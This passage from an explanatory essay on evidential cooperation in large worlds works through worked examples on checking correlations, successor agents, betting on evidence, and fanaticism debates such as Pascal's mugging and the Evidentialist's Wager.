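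The evidence is worth most to her near that 58%, where she should spend up to 29 cents to see it. It is worth only half a cent at 1% and 0.7 cents at 99%, because it will probably just confirm what she should already do, which is refuse at 1% and pay at 99%.

The same reasoning applies to H itself. Suppose the two choices match perfectly if H is true and are unrelated if it is false, and that looking costs f and settles which. Alice always bears f, but she gives up l and receives g only if H is true. In a deal where both sides face the same prices, looking is worthwhile if

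p > f / (g − l)

where p is the probability of H. This threshold and the others in this section for deals that depend on H are new, though they follow from Finnveden's conditions in a few steps.

| Cost of looking | Threshold when $1 buys $3 | Threshold when $1 buys $100 |
|---|---|---|
| No chance to look | 33% | 1% |
| 10 cents | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1 cent | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 cents | 0.05% | 0.001% |

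The size of the deal now matters even when value is linear, because finding out about the correlation costs the same for a deal of any size. If Alice and Bob could each pay $100 to send the other $300, instead of $1 to send $3, spending ten cents to find out would be worthwhile at any probability of correlation above 0.05%.

Real evidence is rarely so reliable, and false alarms do more damage than missed discoveries. In the $3 game, suppose the button shows "favourable" whenever H is true, but also 5% of the time when H is false. If H has a 1% chance of being true, most favourable readings are false alarms. Alice expects to gain 2 cents from the true ones and lose about 5 cents on the false ones, so she loses money on average even if looking is free. To come out ahead, she would need a false-alarm rate below about 2%. If the button instead gave no false alarms but missed a true H one time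 in five, her expected gain would fall only from 2 cents to 1.6.

### How much caution still matters

Finding out first whether H is true greatly reduces what a cautious agent puts at risk, but how far this lowers the probability she needs depends on the kind of caution. With a utility ceiling of 1,000, Alice needed H to be more than 0.1% likely to give up one unit for a million. If she can find out first by giving up a hundredth of a unit, she needs only 0.001%. The difference is larger for big sacrifices. To give up 500 units for a million without finding out first, she would need H to be at least 39% likely. If she can find out by giving up one unit, 0.1% is enough.

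An agent who squares probabilities gains less from checking first. In the deal where $1 buys $100, paying one cent to check H first lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.01% for an agent with linear value, but only from 10% to about 1% for the agent who squares probabilities. Both risk a hundredth as much as before, but because she squares p, her threshold falls only tenfold. An agent who ignores every chance below 0.1% would not spend anything to investigate an H with a probability of 0.05%.

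Even a favourable result can leave some doubt about the correlation. In Finnveden's example, it gives Alice an influence of only 0.5. If Bob would otherwise refuse, this raises the probability that he cooperates from 0% to 50%. If Alice squares probabilities, she values that increase at a quarter of $3, or 75 cents, and still won't pay her dollar. She would pay if the same influence raised Bob's probability from 25% to 75%, which she values at $1.50.

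### Looking in a large world

In a large world, an agent's main worry was that many of her own kind would copy her sacrifice while nobody in the other group helped. If she plans to check for the correlation first, they then copy only the check. In the earlier case of a billion clippers and a billion staplers, each cooperator gives up one unit to create two for the other group. With a 1% chance that H is true, and own-kind influence, *a*, of 0.2 if H is false, cooperating without checking was on average 188 million units worse than refusing.

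Now suppose each agent can spend a hundredth of a unit to check whether H is true. If it is, the clippers gain a billion units and spend ten million on checking. If it is false, an extra 200 million clippers check and learn this, spending two million units in total. On average, checking first and paying only if H is true is better than refusing by about 7.9 million units.

The general condition changes in the same way. Let s be an agent's average own-kind influence, which is p + (1 − p) × a, and let φ be the cost of looking as a fraction of the cost of that agent's part in the deal. Without a check, the leverage product G had to exceed (s/p)². With one, it has to satisfy

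G > (1 + φ × s/p)²

For an agent who squares probabilities, 1 − a + a/p² replaces s/p in both formulas. (The condition here comes from Finnveden's original essay. His companion essay, *Asymmetric ECL with evidence*, discusses evidence in large worlds.) In the table, H again has a probability of 1%, and looking costs a hundredth as much as acting.

| Own-kind influence if H is false (a) | Linear value, no check | Linear value, with check | Squared probabilities, no check | Squared probabilities, with check |
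|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 4 | 100 million | 10,200 |
| 0.2 | 433 | 1.46 | 4 million | 441 |
| 0.01 | 3.96 | 1.04 | 10,200 | 4.04 |
| 0.001 | 1.21 | 1.02 | 121 | 1.23 |

In this example, a cautious agent who can check for the correlation first needs about the same leverage as an agent with linear value who can't. The cautious agent squares the 1% chance, which reduces its weight to a hundredth of what it was, but checking reduces what she stakes by the same factor.

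A check would also answer part of DiGiovanni's objection that agents may correlate mainly with those who share their values. Adding a 9% chance that everyone matches only their own kind raised the leverage needed from 1.21 to about 102 when *a* was 0.001. If agents could distinguish that possibility from H at a hundredth of the cost of acting, the leverage needed would fall back to about 1.21. But if the check showed that DiGiovanni was right, they would still have no deal.

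All of this depends on whether Alice can check for the correlation. She can in principle learn more about which algorithm Bob follows, but if she doubts her method for judging correlations, she can only think harder. A favourable conclusion may then be little more than a change of opinion, and nobody can measure its false-alarm rate. Bob must also reach the same conclusion by his own thinking. So the deals that look cheapest in the table need evidence that may be unavailable for doubts about the method, which threaten those deals most.

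### Whose influence to investigate

When Alice and Bob both learn whether H is true, each finds out about influence in both directions. But influence can be stronger in one direction than the other, and then it matters which direction an agent investigates. Finnveden gives an example in which three agents stand in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the neighbour on their right. Before choosing, each agent usually learns what that neighbour did. The agent then has little influence over the neighbour on the right, whose choice is already known, but possibly a lot over the neighbour on the left. Someone has to go first without real information, which weakens the effect with three agents, but in a larger circle any given agent is less likely to have gone first.

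He then lets Alice, Bob and Carol investigate the influences in their ring, where Alice has influence over Bob, Bob over Carol and Carol over Alice. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Each influence is now either 1 or 0, with equal probability and independently of the other two. An agent can pay 10 cents to find out the value of any one of them.

Without checking, Alice does best to pay Carol, as before, and expects to gain $0.50.

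If Bob follows the same policy as Alice, she expects to gain less by checking whether she influences him before she pays than by never checking. Checking saves her dollar half the time, which is worth 50 cents, because she has no reason to pay if she doesn't influence Bob. But Bob also checks whether he influences Carol, and pays Alice only if he does. So Alice benefits only if both she and Bob have influence, which has a probability of 25%. Her expected gain is 0.25 × $3 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.15.

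Alice should instead find out whether Carol influences her, and pay Carol only if so. Bob likewise checks whether Alice influences him, and pays her only if she does. Alice loses nothing by Bob's condition, because he withholds his $3 only when she has no influence over him, and in that case her choice was no evidence about his payment. She saves her own dollar half the time, so her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.90.

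| Alice's policy | Expected gain when each link is 50% likely | Probability each link must exceed if checking is free |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol without checking | $0.50 | 33% |
| Pay Carol if Alice influences Bob | $0.15 | 33% |
| Pay Carol if Carol influences Alice | $0.90 | 0% |

The last column extends Finnveden's example to unlikely links. If Alice investigates her own influence, she pays less often but also receives proportionally less often, so the threshold stays at one third even if the evidence is free. If she investigates Carol's influence and checking is free, any positive probability of a link makes the deal worthwhile. At a probability of 1%, she should be willing to spend up to 2 cents investigating Carol's influence and nothing investigating her own.

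Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild". Taken literally, it suggests that agents should decide how much influence they have from first impressions and never think about it again, unless the answer matters for something else. He is still puzzled by it, but somewhat reassured that agents in the symmetric case do what common sense recommends.

Finnveden also compares the situation to a market. If Alice believes she has influence over Bob, she cares more about what he does, like a buyer who values his goods highly. Sellers benefit from knowing who values their goods most, because they can then sell to those people. Similarly, Alice can use information about who has influence over her. But learning what goods are worth can also shift bargaining power, making one trader richer at another's expense. In expectation, this shift is neutral for traders who don't mind risk and bad for those who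 do. Finnveden suggests that it might be best for everyone to commit to their current shares of bargaining power before investigating, though he hasn't shown that this is optimal.

### Evidence that destroys influence

These results rely on the earlier assumption, which Finnveden calls "no prediction", that Bob observes nothing that depends on Alice's action, apart from his own choice and its effects. Agents who can predict each other have a second reason to cooperate, because Bob may pay if he predicts that Alice will. The advice about whom to investigate can then fail. In Newcomb's problem, an agent clearly has reason to find out how accurate the predictor is, which amounts to finding out about her own influence. If other agents observed that people like Alice investigate before paying, they might also respond in ways that hurt her, and she would have to weigh that harm against the benefit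 of investigating.

Even without prediction, some facts are dangerous to use. Suppose Alice has decided to pay Carol and then estimates Carol's influence over her, taking that decision as given. The probability that Alice pays is now 1 whatever Carol does, so the estimated influence is 1 − 1 = 0. If Alice had decided to refuse, it would be 0 − 0 = 0. Either way, she would conclude that Carol has no influence over her and that she has no reason to help Carol. If everyone in the ring reasoned like this, they would all stop paying.

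Finnveden proposes that Alice can use any evidence except her own choice and whatever that choice causes. Such evidence leaves Carol's expected influence unchanged, whereas using Alice's own choice always reduces it to zero. Thinking harder about H carries a similar risk, because it might show Alice what Bob will do. Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats this as a more general danger. People who follow evidential decision theory can influence only what they have not yet learned, so they could lose power by learning too much too early.

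An agent can also learn too much about her own position. Suppose either Alice or Bob will receive some money, with equal probability, and whoever gets it can spend $1 to give the other $3. If Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob's policy, she expects to gain 25 cents from a policy of sharing. Half the time she gives up $1, and half the time Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to send her $3. Once she learns that the money is hers, she has nothing to gain by sharing. If she learns this before she can commit to sharing, Bob loses his chance of help, and by the same reasoning she should have expected to lose hers.

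### Acting on the evidence later

Investigating a correlation may change which agents the investigator correlates with. Suppose Alice spends a year studying how distant minds work. Her choices may then be better evidence about other well-informed agents than about the beginners she once resembled. An evidential agent who can shape her successor (her future self or someone else acting for her) therefore has to decide whose correlations the successor should act on.

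Finnveden argues that someone making a successor should want it to act on the probabilities she started with. In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the two successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. One type of successor always refuses to pay. The other type takes whichever action has the highest expected value by the probabilities its maker started with, and any two successors of this type will almost certainly make the same choice.

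Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will pick the second type. If she picks it too, her successor will calculate that paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, and it will pay. But Alice believes her choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do. From her point of view, her successor would pay a dollar for nothing, so she picks the type that always refuses. The calculation would be very different if each side could see the other's choice of successor, because that would break the no-prediction assumption.

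So Alice wants a successor that helps the agents who had influence over her when she chose it, and that keeps investigating who they were. Finnveden is unsure what algorithm would do this. If Alice's successor is an ordinary evidential agent with her values, it will act on its own correlations instead. Evidence is then useful to Alice mainly when it applies to both of them. Her successor has no reason to act on evidence that shows only that Carol had influence over Alice, and Alice has no reason to spend resources on evidence that shows only that Carol has influence over the successor. A conditional deal can fail for either reason, even when the evidence is accurate and takes few resources to gather.

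### When a deal becomes a bet

Alice and Bob may also disagree about how likely the evidence is to be favourable. In the symmetric game, suppose Alice thinks the probability is 10% and Bob thinks it is 50%. If both look at the evidence and pay only when it is favourable, Alice expects to gain 5 cents and Bob 25 cents, before the cost of looking. The plan suits both if looking costs less than 5 cents. If looking costs between 5 and 25 cents, the plan suits only Bob, so he can't treat his decision to look as a sign that Alice will look too.

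Different terms may make some of these deals worthwhile for both sides. At a cost of 8 cents, both would expect to gain if Bob paid between $1.20 and $1.34 after good news in return for Alice's dollar, with each dollar still bringing the other side $3.

Because they disagree, Alice and Bob could also agree that Alice pays after good news and Bob pays after bad news. Alice's influence after bad news is only 0.1, but she thinks bad news is 90% likely. She expects to receive 0.9 × 0.1 × $3 = 27 cents and pay 10 cents, for a gain of 17 cents instead of 5. Bob thinks both results are equally likely, so he still expects to gain 25 cents. If he pays only 90 cents and sends $2.70, Alice expects to gain about 14 cents and Bob 30, so both prefer this to paying only after good news.

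Alice and Bob have turned the deal into a bet on the evidence. Finnveden points out that people can bet on any disagreement, not just one about correlation, and that those with bad judgement will lose. The bet depends on Alice and Bob having different priors, as does any disagreement that persists once both sides know about it. It also makes the deal less efficient, because Bob now pays when influence is weak. If they agreed on the probability of good news, whatever it was, their combined expected gain would be 50 to 70 cents lower under the version with equal payments than under the ordinary conditional deal.

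Agents who agree on every probability can still bet if they weight those probabilities differently. Someone who treats a 1% chance of favourable evidence as if it were 3% would pay up to $3 for a promise of $100 if that evidence appears, and an agent with linear value would expect to profit by selling that promise for anything above $1.

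## What these deals show about expected-value reasoning

An agent with linear value can profit from someone who overweights small chances. But however unlikely she thinks it is that a promise will be kept, anyone can persuade her to give something up for it by promising more. The same is true of a deal that depends on the strong-correlation hypothesis, H.

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure good and any probability, however tiny, there is some larger good that would be better to have with that probability. Most people find at least some consequences of this view absurd, and critics of evidential cooperation suspect that such cooperation relies on those consequences.

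### Deals and muggings

The standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back more tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his promise, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet holds. Pascal replies that he might accept those odds for a promise of 100 livres, but that the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000.

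The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to deliver on any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected benefit is 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. Pascal values happy days linearly, so he hands over the wallet.

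The mugger wins because he hears the probability before he chooses how much to promise. A distant partner can't do that, because he never learns what probability Alice gives to H. The partner must also expect to gain from the deal. Suppose Alice gives up one unit and receives a million if H is true, and she and Bob both give H a probability of 0.1%. Bob will play his part only if he stands to receive more than 1,000 times what he gives up. Alice stands to receive a million times what she gives up, so the leverage product, G, must be more than a billion. A mugger with magical powers can promise any amount, but Bob's resources and his knowledge of what Alice values limit G.

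Pascal's remark about the 20,000 livres suggests another defence. If the probability that the mugger will pay falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise never raises the deal's expected value. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. He avoids it by asking for a single probability that covers every promise, and Pascal could have declined to give one.

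Alice can't rely on the same defence, because whether two minds match doesn't usually depend on how much one can do for the other. It might if the partners who could do the most for her were also the least like her. An agent who controls a galaxy can deliver more than someone in Alice's position, but is less likely to reason as she does. If p is 0.1% for a partner who can deliver 1,000 units, and one in a million for a partner who can deliver a million, the expected benefit is one unit in both cases. She should therefore estimate p for the partners who could provide the benefit, not for distant agents in general.

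The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more general "leverage penalty", under which the more people a decision would supposedly affect, the less likely any given person is to be the one making it. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could penalise hypotheses that are probable enough to take seriously. The penalty applies to Pascal because he would have to be in an extraordinary position for the mugger's story to be true. It has little force against evidential cooperation, where Alice would be one of a vast number of agents who all have similar influence over one another.

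Still, a deal can resemble a Pascal's mugging even though nobody promises anything. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the stranger wants Pascal to buy him a pint, and the stakes are large because of plausible facts about the long-term future rather than the stranger's word. An evidential cooperator who points to the size of the universe may seem to be making the same kind of argument.

### When numbers multiply only the benefit

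In most deals, a larger universe multiplies the possible losses along with the gains, so the stakes rise but what an agent should do stays the same. The exception is when nobody follows her if H is false. Suppose that each clipper and each stapler can again give up one unit to create two for the other group. A clipper whom nobody follows if H is false then risks only her own unit, but if H is true, the clippers gain one unit each. With a billion clippers, she should cooperate if the probability of H is more than about one in a billion, and with a trillion clippers, the threshold falls to about one in a trillion. Here a vast population does create a Pascalian deal, because the possible gain grows without limit while the possible loss stays the same.

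In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues use expected-value reasoning to argue for evidential decision theory itself. In their main example, one box contains a single dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A second box contains ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. Taking both boxes saves one more life by causal reasoning, but taking only the second saves 8.8 more lives on average by evidential reasoning.

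Someone who gives evidential decision theory a probability of 1% should still take both boxes if only her own choice is at stake, because 1% of 8.8 lives is less than 99% of one. But if evidential decision theory is correct, she should also count similar agents who face similar choices. Suppose each of them is one percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 such agents would be enough to make taking one box the better choice. They think there could easily be far more, and conclude that altruists should usually follow evidential decision theory even if they have much more confidence in causal decision theory.

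This assumes that an agent should hedge between decision theories, giving more weight to the one with higher stakes. Two versions of Newcomb's problem are offered in support. In the first, the visible box contains a stick of gum, and the closed box may contain a million doses of a cure. In the second, the visible box contains a million doses, and the closed box may contain another million plus a stick of gum. It seems right to take only the closed box in the first version and both boxes in the second. Neither decision theory gives both answers, but an agent who hedges would.

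MacAskill and colleagues accept that hedging has problems. An agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct should presumably also be unsure how to hedge, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. They leave open whether one should hedge, and argue only about what follows if one should.

The Wager can justify a deal only if someone certain of evidential decision theory would accept it. Suppose an agent has an influence of 0.1 over the other group and 0.2 over her own, there are a billion agents in each, and each stapler would make 2.5 paperclips in return for one clipper's sacrifice. If evidential decision theory is correct, a clipper who cooperates expects a gain of 50 million paperclips (250 million received, minus 200 million given up). If causal decision theory is correct, she loses one. A hedger with linear value should therefore cooperate if she gives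 evidential decision theory more than about one chance in 50 million. But these influences require G to be above 4. If G were 3, the deal would be bad on both theories, and no mixture of them could make it good. (This application to deals is new.)

Whether the Wager is fanatical depends on how small the credence in evidential decision theory is. A credence of 1% is modest for a view that many philosophers hold, and defenders of ECL say that nobody should be confident enough in causal decision theory for the comparison with Pascal's mugging to apply. They concede that the comparison would apply to someone who thought evidential reasoning absurd and cooperated only because of the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues argue that in an infinite universe, if we compare the expected value of two acts within larger and larger regions, any credence in evidential decision theory above zero is enough for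 the Wager to succeed once the region is large enough.

### Agents who do the opposite

Some philosophers answer the mugger by saying that Pascal might, with the same tiny probability, receive an equally vast reward for keeping his wallet. In evidential cooperation, the corresponding possibility is that some agents tend to do the opposite of what Alice does. If there were as many of these negatively correlated agents as positively correlated ones, her choice would be no evidence about the total number of cooperators.

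MacAskill and colleagues reply, as Wilkinson does, that such agents are probably in the minority. They add that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. And if most agents did the opposite, evidential decision theory would tell her to take both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher on that theory.

A critic of the second part of this reply has pointed out that even if an exact balance is unlikely, Alice still needs to know which way the imbalance goes. If she thinks both directions are equally likely, the two possibilities cancel out in her expectations, however large the actual imbalance is.

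The critic was also thinking of agents who choose as Alice does but want the opposite. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of an "evil twin" who matches an agent's choice perfectly and donates his winnings to an anti-charity, where each dollar cancels one of hers. If he wins half as much as she does, the amount at stake for her on the evidential calculation falls from $9,600 to $4,800.

The critic later accepted that agents with opposite values are probably outnumbered. Evolution may favour some values over others wherever it takes place, and the way a mind makes decisions may be linked to what it values. If so, the link between decisions and values means there are fewer evil twins, which strengthens the case for the Wager. But it weakens the case for deals because, as DiGiovanni and Buhler explain, it gives Alice less influence over potential trading partners.

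In a large-world deal, negatively correlated agents do the most harm when they are concentrated in the other group. Suppose Alice's influence over the other group would be 0.1 if they all tended to follow her, but a fifth of them tend to do the opposite to the same degree. Her average influence falls to 0.06. If her influence over her own kind is 0.2, and the other side is in the same position, G must exceed about 11 instead of 4. But if a fifth of her own kind also tend to do the opposite, her influence over them falls to 0.12, and G again only has to exceed 4.

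### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then offers further swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

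Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles on tiny chances of enormous payoffs has at least one of three uncomfortable features. It may be *reckless*, which is their word for fanatical. It may be *timid*, so that sometimes no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Or it may be *non-transitive*, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

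If the tickets give units of value instead of years, we can work out where each kind of agent would stop trading.

An agent with linear value makes all 50,000 trades. An agent who squares probabilities also makes them all, because each trade still makes her ticket almost ten times as valuable to her. Beckstead and Thomas point out that risk-weighting alone never prevents recklessness.

An agent with a utility ceiling of 1,000 stops after four trades, when she has a 99.6% chance of 10,000 units. She is timid, because she would refuse to swap this for a 99.5% chance of any amount, however large. An agent who ignores probabilities below 0.1% accepts about 6,900 trades and then refuses the next one, whatever it offers, so she is also timid, but only near her cut-off.

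An agent with non-transitive preferences can accept every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But someone could then charge her a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first, and lead her through the trades again. Beckstead and Thomas don't explore rejecting transitivity in depth, though they think it fair to take their paradox as some evidence for doing so.

Now take the million-unit deal again, with H at a probability of 0.1% and no way to divide the deal.

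| Agent | What she does | What she must also accept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value | Accepts; the deal is worth 999 units to her | She would give up the same unit at one in a trillion for a large enough benefit |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | Accepts, but only just; it is worth 0.0005 | At 0.0999% she would refuse any benefit at all |
| Squares probabilities | Is exactly indifferent | She would accept for one unit more, and is still reckless |
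| Ignores chances below 1% | Refuses | She would refuse any benefit, but at just over 1% she would accept this one |
| Ignores chances below one in 10,000 | Accepts | She faces the same sudden change at a lower probability |
| Non-transitive | May do either | She can prefer each step towards a gamble and still reject the gamble |

Accepting the deal doesn't make an agent a fanatic, since the agent with bounded utility accepts it too. Bounded utility isn't needed to refuse the deal either, because an agent with unbounded utility who cubed probabilities would refuse it and still be reckless.

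### The cost of a ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity leads to strange choices even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to her maximum utility, and she must choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives her ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If she is close enough to the maximum, she should choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery.

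Another of their arguments starts with a raffle that has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer could redesign the machine to save 10,000 lives, but with a 1% chance that it fails and saves only 999. That seems clearly better. A second redesign, with the same 1% chance of failure, saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails, which seems better still. After a thousand redesigns, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and the machine saves nobody if it fails. A timid agent must say that, in some case like this, the final design is no better than the original, so she has to reject at least one of the improvements.

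A ceiling on value doesn't even prevent an agent from acting on unlikely possibilities. In another example, the people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors lived equally well, though a conspiracy might have hidden a terrible past. They can choose an option that modestly benefits everyone alive if the official history is true, or one that benefits a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the value of the whole world has a ceiling, the second option may be better, because a good past leaves so little room for improvement. Similarly, if Alice had a ceiling and believed that the universe was probably already excellent, her decision could depend on an unlikely hypothesis about how bad it was.

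### The case for a ceiling

The main argument for a ceiling is about consistency. Suppose Alice doesn't know how much her partners could deliver if H is true. She gives a probability of one half to 2 units, a quarter to 4, an eighth to 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected benefit, and the list never ends, so the expected benefit is infinite. If she values units linearly, she should accept any finite loss for any positive chance that H is true.

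This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, an old problem for linear value. Whatever amount her partners provided would be finite, and she would rather swap it for a fresh run of the gamble. The gamble is therefore better than each of its possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas find it very plausible that one option is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other, but this principle would make the gamble better than itself.

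The problem is not limited to expected utility theory. Any reckless theory produces a gamble that is better than all of its outcomes, unless it violates the even more basic principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) calls such gambles "improper", a term from Russell's work with Isaacs. An agent with a utility ceiling never encounters one.

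Reckless agents also tend to become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good is better than any sure good, the same chance of an infinite good must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could spend its resources on building a utopia or on researching ways to achieve infinite value. The civilisation is almost certain that infinite value can't be achieved. If it were reckless, it would probably keep funding the research even as success looked less and less likely, unless it became completely certain of failure.

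Adopting a ceiling may not let Alice escape this, because she could be wrong about value. Beckstead and Thomas show that if an agent applies expected utility theory to uncertainty between theories of value, any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless. Suppose Alice is 99% confident in a ceiling of 1,000 and 1% confident that value is linear, and the first unit counts equally on both views. The million-unit deal is then worth about 10 units to her, and she should accept it at any probability above about 0.009%. For a benefit of a trillion units, a probability of one in ten billion would be enough. She could avoid this by acting only on the view she finds most likely, but then she couldn't use the Evidentialist's Wager either, since it relies on the same kind of hedging.

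### Defending fanaticism

Wilkinson defends fanaticism with an argument about the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. He shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism will sometimes deny that a risky option is better than a safe one, even though enough uncertainty about distant events makes the risky option stochastically dominate the safe one, as in Tarsney's result. She must then prefer the risky option while she is uncertain about what happened in the Indus Valley. But if she learned what had happened there, she would no longer think it better, whatever she found. Wilkinson thinks it absurd for her to hold a preference that she knows any answer would overturn.

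Russell replies that fanatics are in the same position. If one of two independent St Petersburg-style gambles pays slightly more than the other at every stage, it is the better gamble. But once a fanatic learns what it has paid, she has only a finite amount, which is no better than the other gamble while that is unresolved. She knows in advance that any result would overturn her preference. So if we accept stochastic dominance, the principle behind Wilkinson's argument also counts against fanaticism.

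Russell makes a similar reply to Beckstead and Thomas's argument that timid agents let events in distant galaxies affect their choices. The natural objection to such choices relies on a principle that leads to a contradiction, namely that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Suppose gamble W creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, depending on when a coin first lands heads. Gambles X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each possible outcome has one life fewer, so W is better than either. The principle implies that a copy of W here and another far away are together better than X here and Y far away.

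An extra coin toss now determines what X and Y create. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. Each still has the required probabilities, but together they always create twice as many lives as W. The two copies do the same, so X and Y together can't be better than the copies. Russell notes that a restricted principle, covering only gambles with a finite number of outcomes, avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. But he sees no clear reason to accept the restricted version if the general one is false.

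He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks every consistent view is very strange. This means Alice can't justify either a ceiling on value or linear value just by showing that the other has absurd consequences.

### What a refusal is evidence for

Suppose someone feels certain that Alice should refuse the million-unit deal. An agent who has linear value and maximises expected value should accept it, so this intuition is evidence against combining linear value with expected-value maximisation. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the person is really responding to the numbers in the example.

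People don't normally ignore a 0.1% probability when the stakes are high. In one of Russell's examples, Kayla has a cough that is almost certainly caused by an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday party in case she has COVID-19 and infects her grandfather. Few people would call her a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas add that people can't easily picture enormous payoffs, and that when a probability is tiny, people naturally wonder whether the evidence is reliable or someone is tricking them.

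A deal that depends on H raises even more doubts of this kind. The person may reject evidential decision theory, think that 0.1% is too high for H, or doubt that Alice's partners know what she values. We can remove these doubts by replacing H with an ordinary lottery and asking whether it is better to save one person for certain or to have a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million. If the person would take the chance in the lottery but not in the deal, they are objecting to H or to evidential reasoning, not to linear value.

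Someone with linear value can also have good reason to distrust her own calculation. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities. Suppose Alice looks at 1,000 hypotheses like H, and careful reflection would put each of them at one in a hundred million. If she misjudges one of them as 0.1%, she will act on it, giving up a unit for a benefit that, by the careful estimate, has an expected value of a hundredth of a unit. Such a mistake is especially dangerous with H because no outcome would ever reveal it to her.

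If the person would also refuse the lottery, that is better evidence against maximising expected value with linear value, but it still doesn't show what should replace it. To tell the alternatives apart, we would have to vary the example. Raising the benefit to a billion should persuade an agent who squares probabilities, but not one whose ceiling is too low for the original deal. Shrinking the whole deal to a thousandth of its size should persuade only the agent with the ceiling.

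None of these answers would count against deals that don't depend on an enormous benefit. For example, with G at only 4 and an own-kind influence of 0.001 if H is false, a 1% chance of H was enough to make the deal worthwhile for a clipper with linear value. Someone could still object that she would be 99% likely to lose, but that is an objection to risk, and a ceiling on value would address it only if the ceiling were low compared with the total gains at stake.

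Another response is to stop looking for a theory that handles every case. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, treats formal decision theory as a tool people can sometimes set aside without being irrational. When it leads to paradox, they can make decisions without it, as people did for most of history. That may be enough for Pascal, who only has to decide whether to keep his wallet. But an evidential cooperator's choice also has to be evidence about someone else's. If Alice follows a rule for ordinary deals and abandons it by intuition when the numbers get too big, she has little reason to think that Bob will abandon it at the same point.
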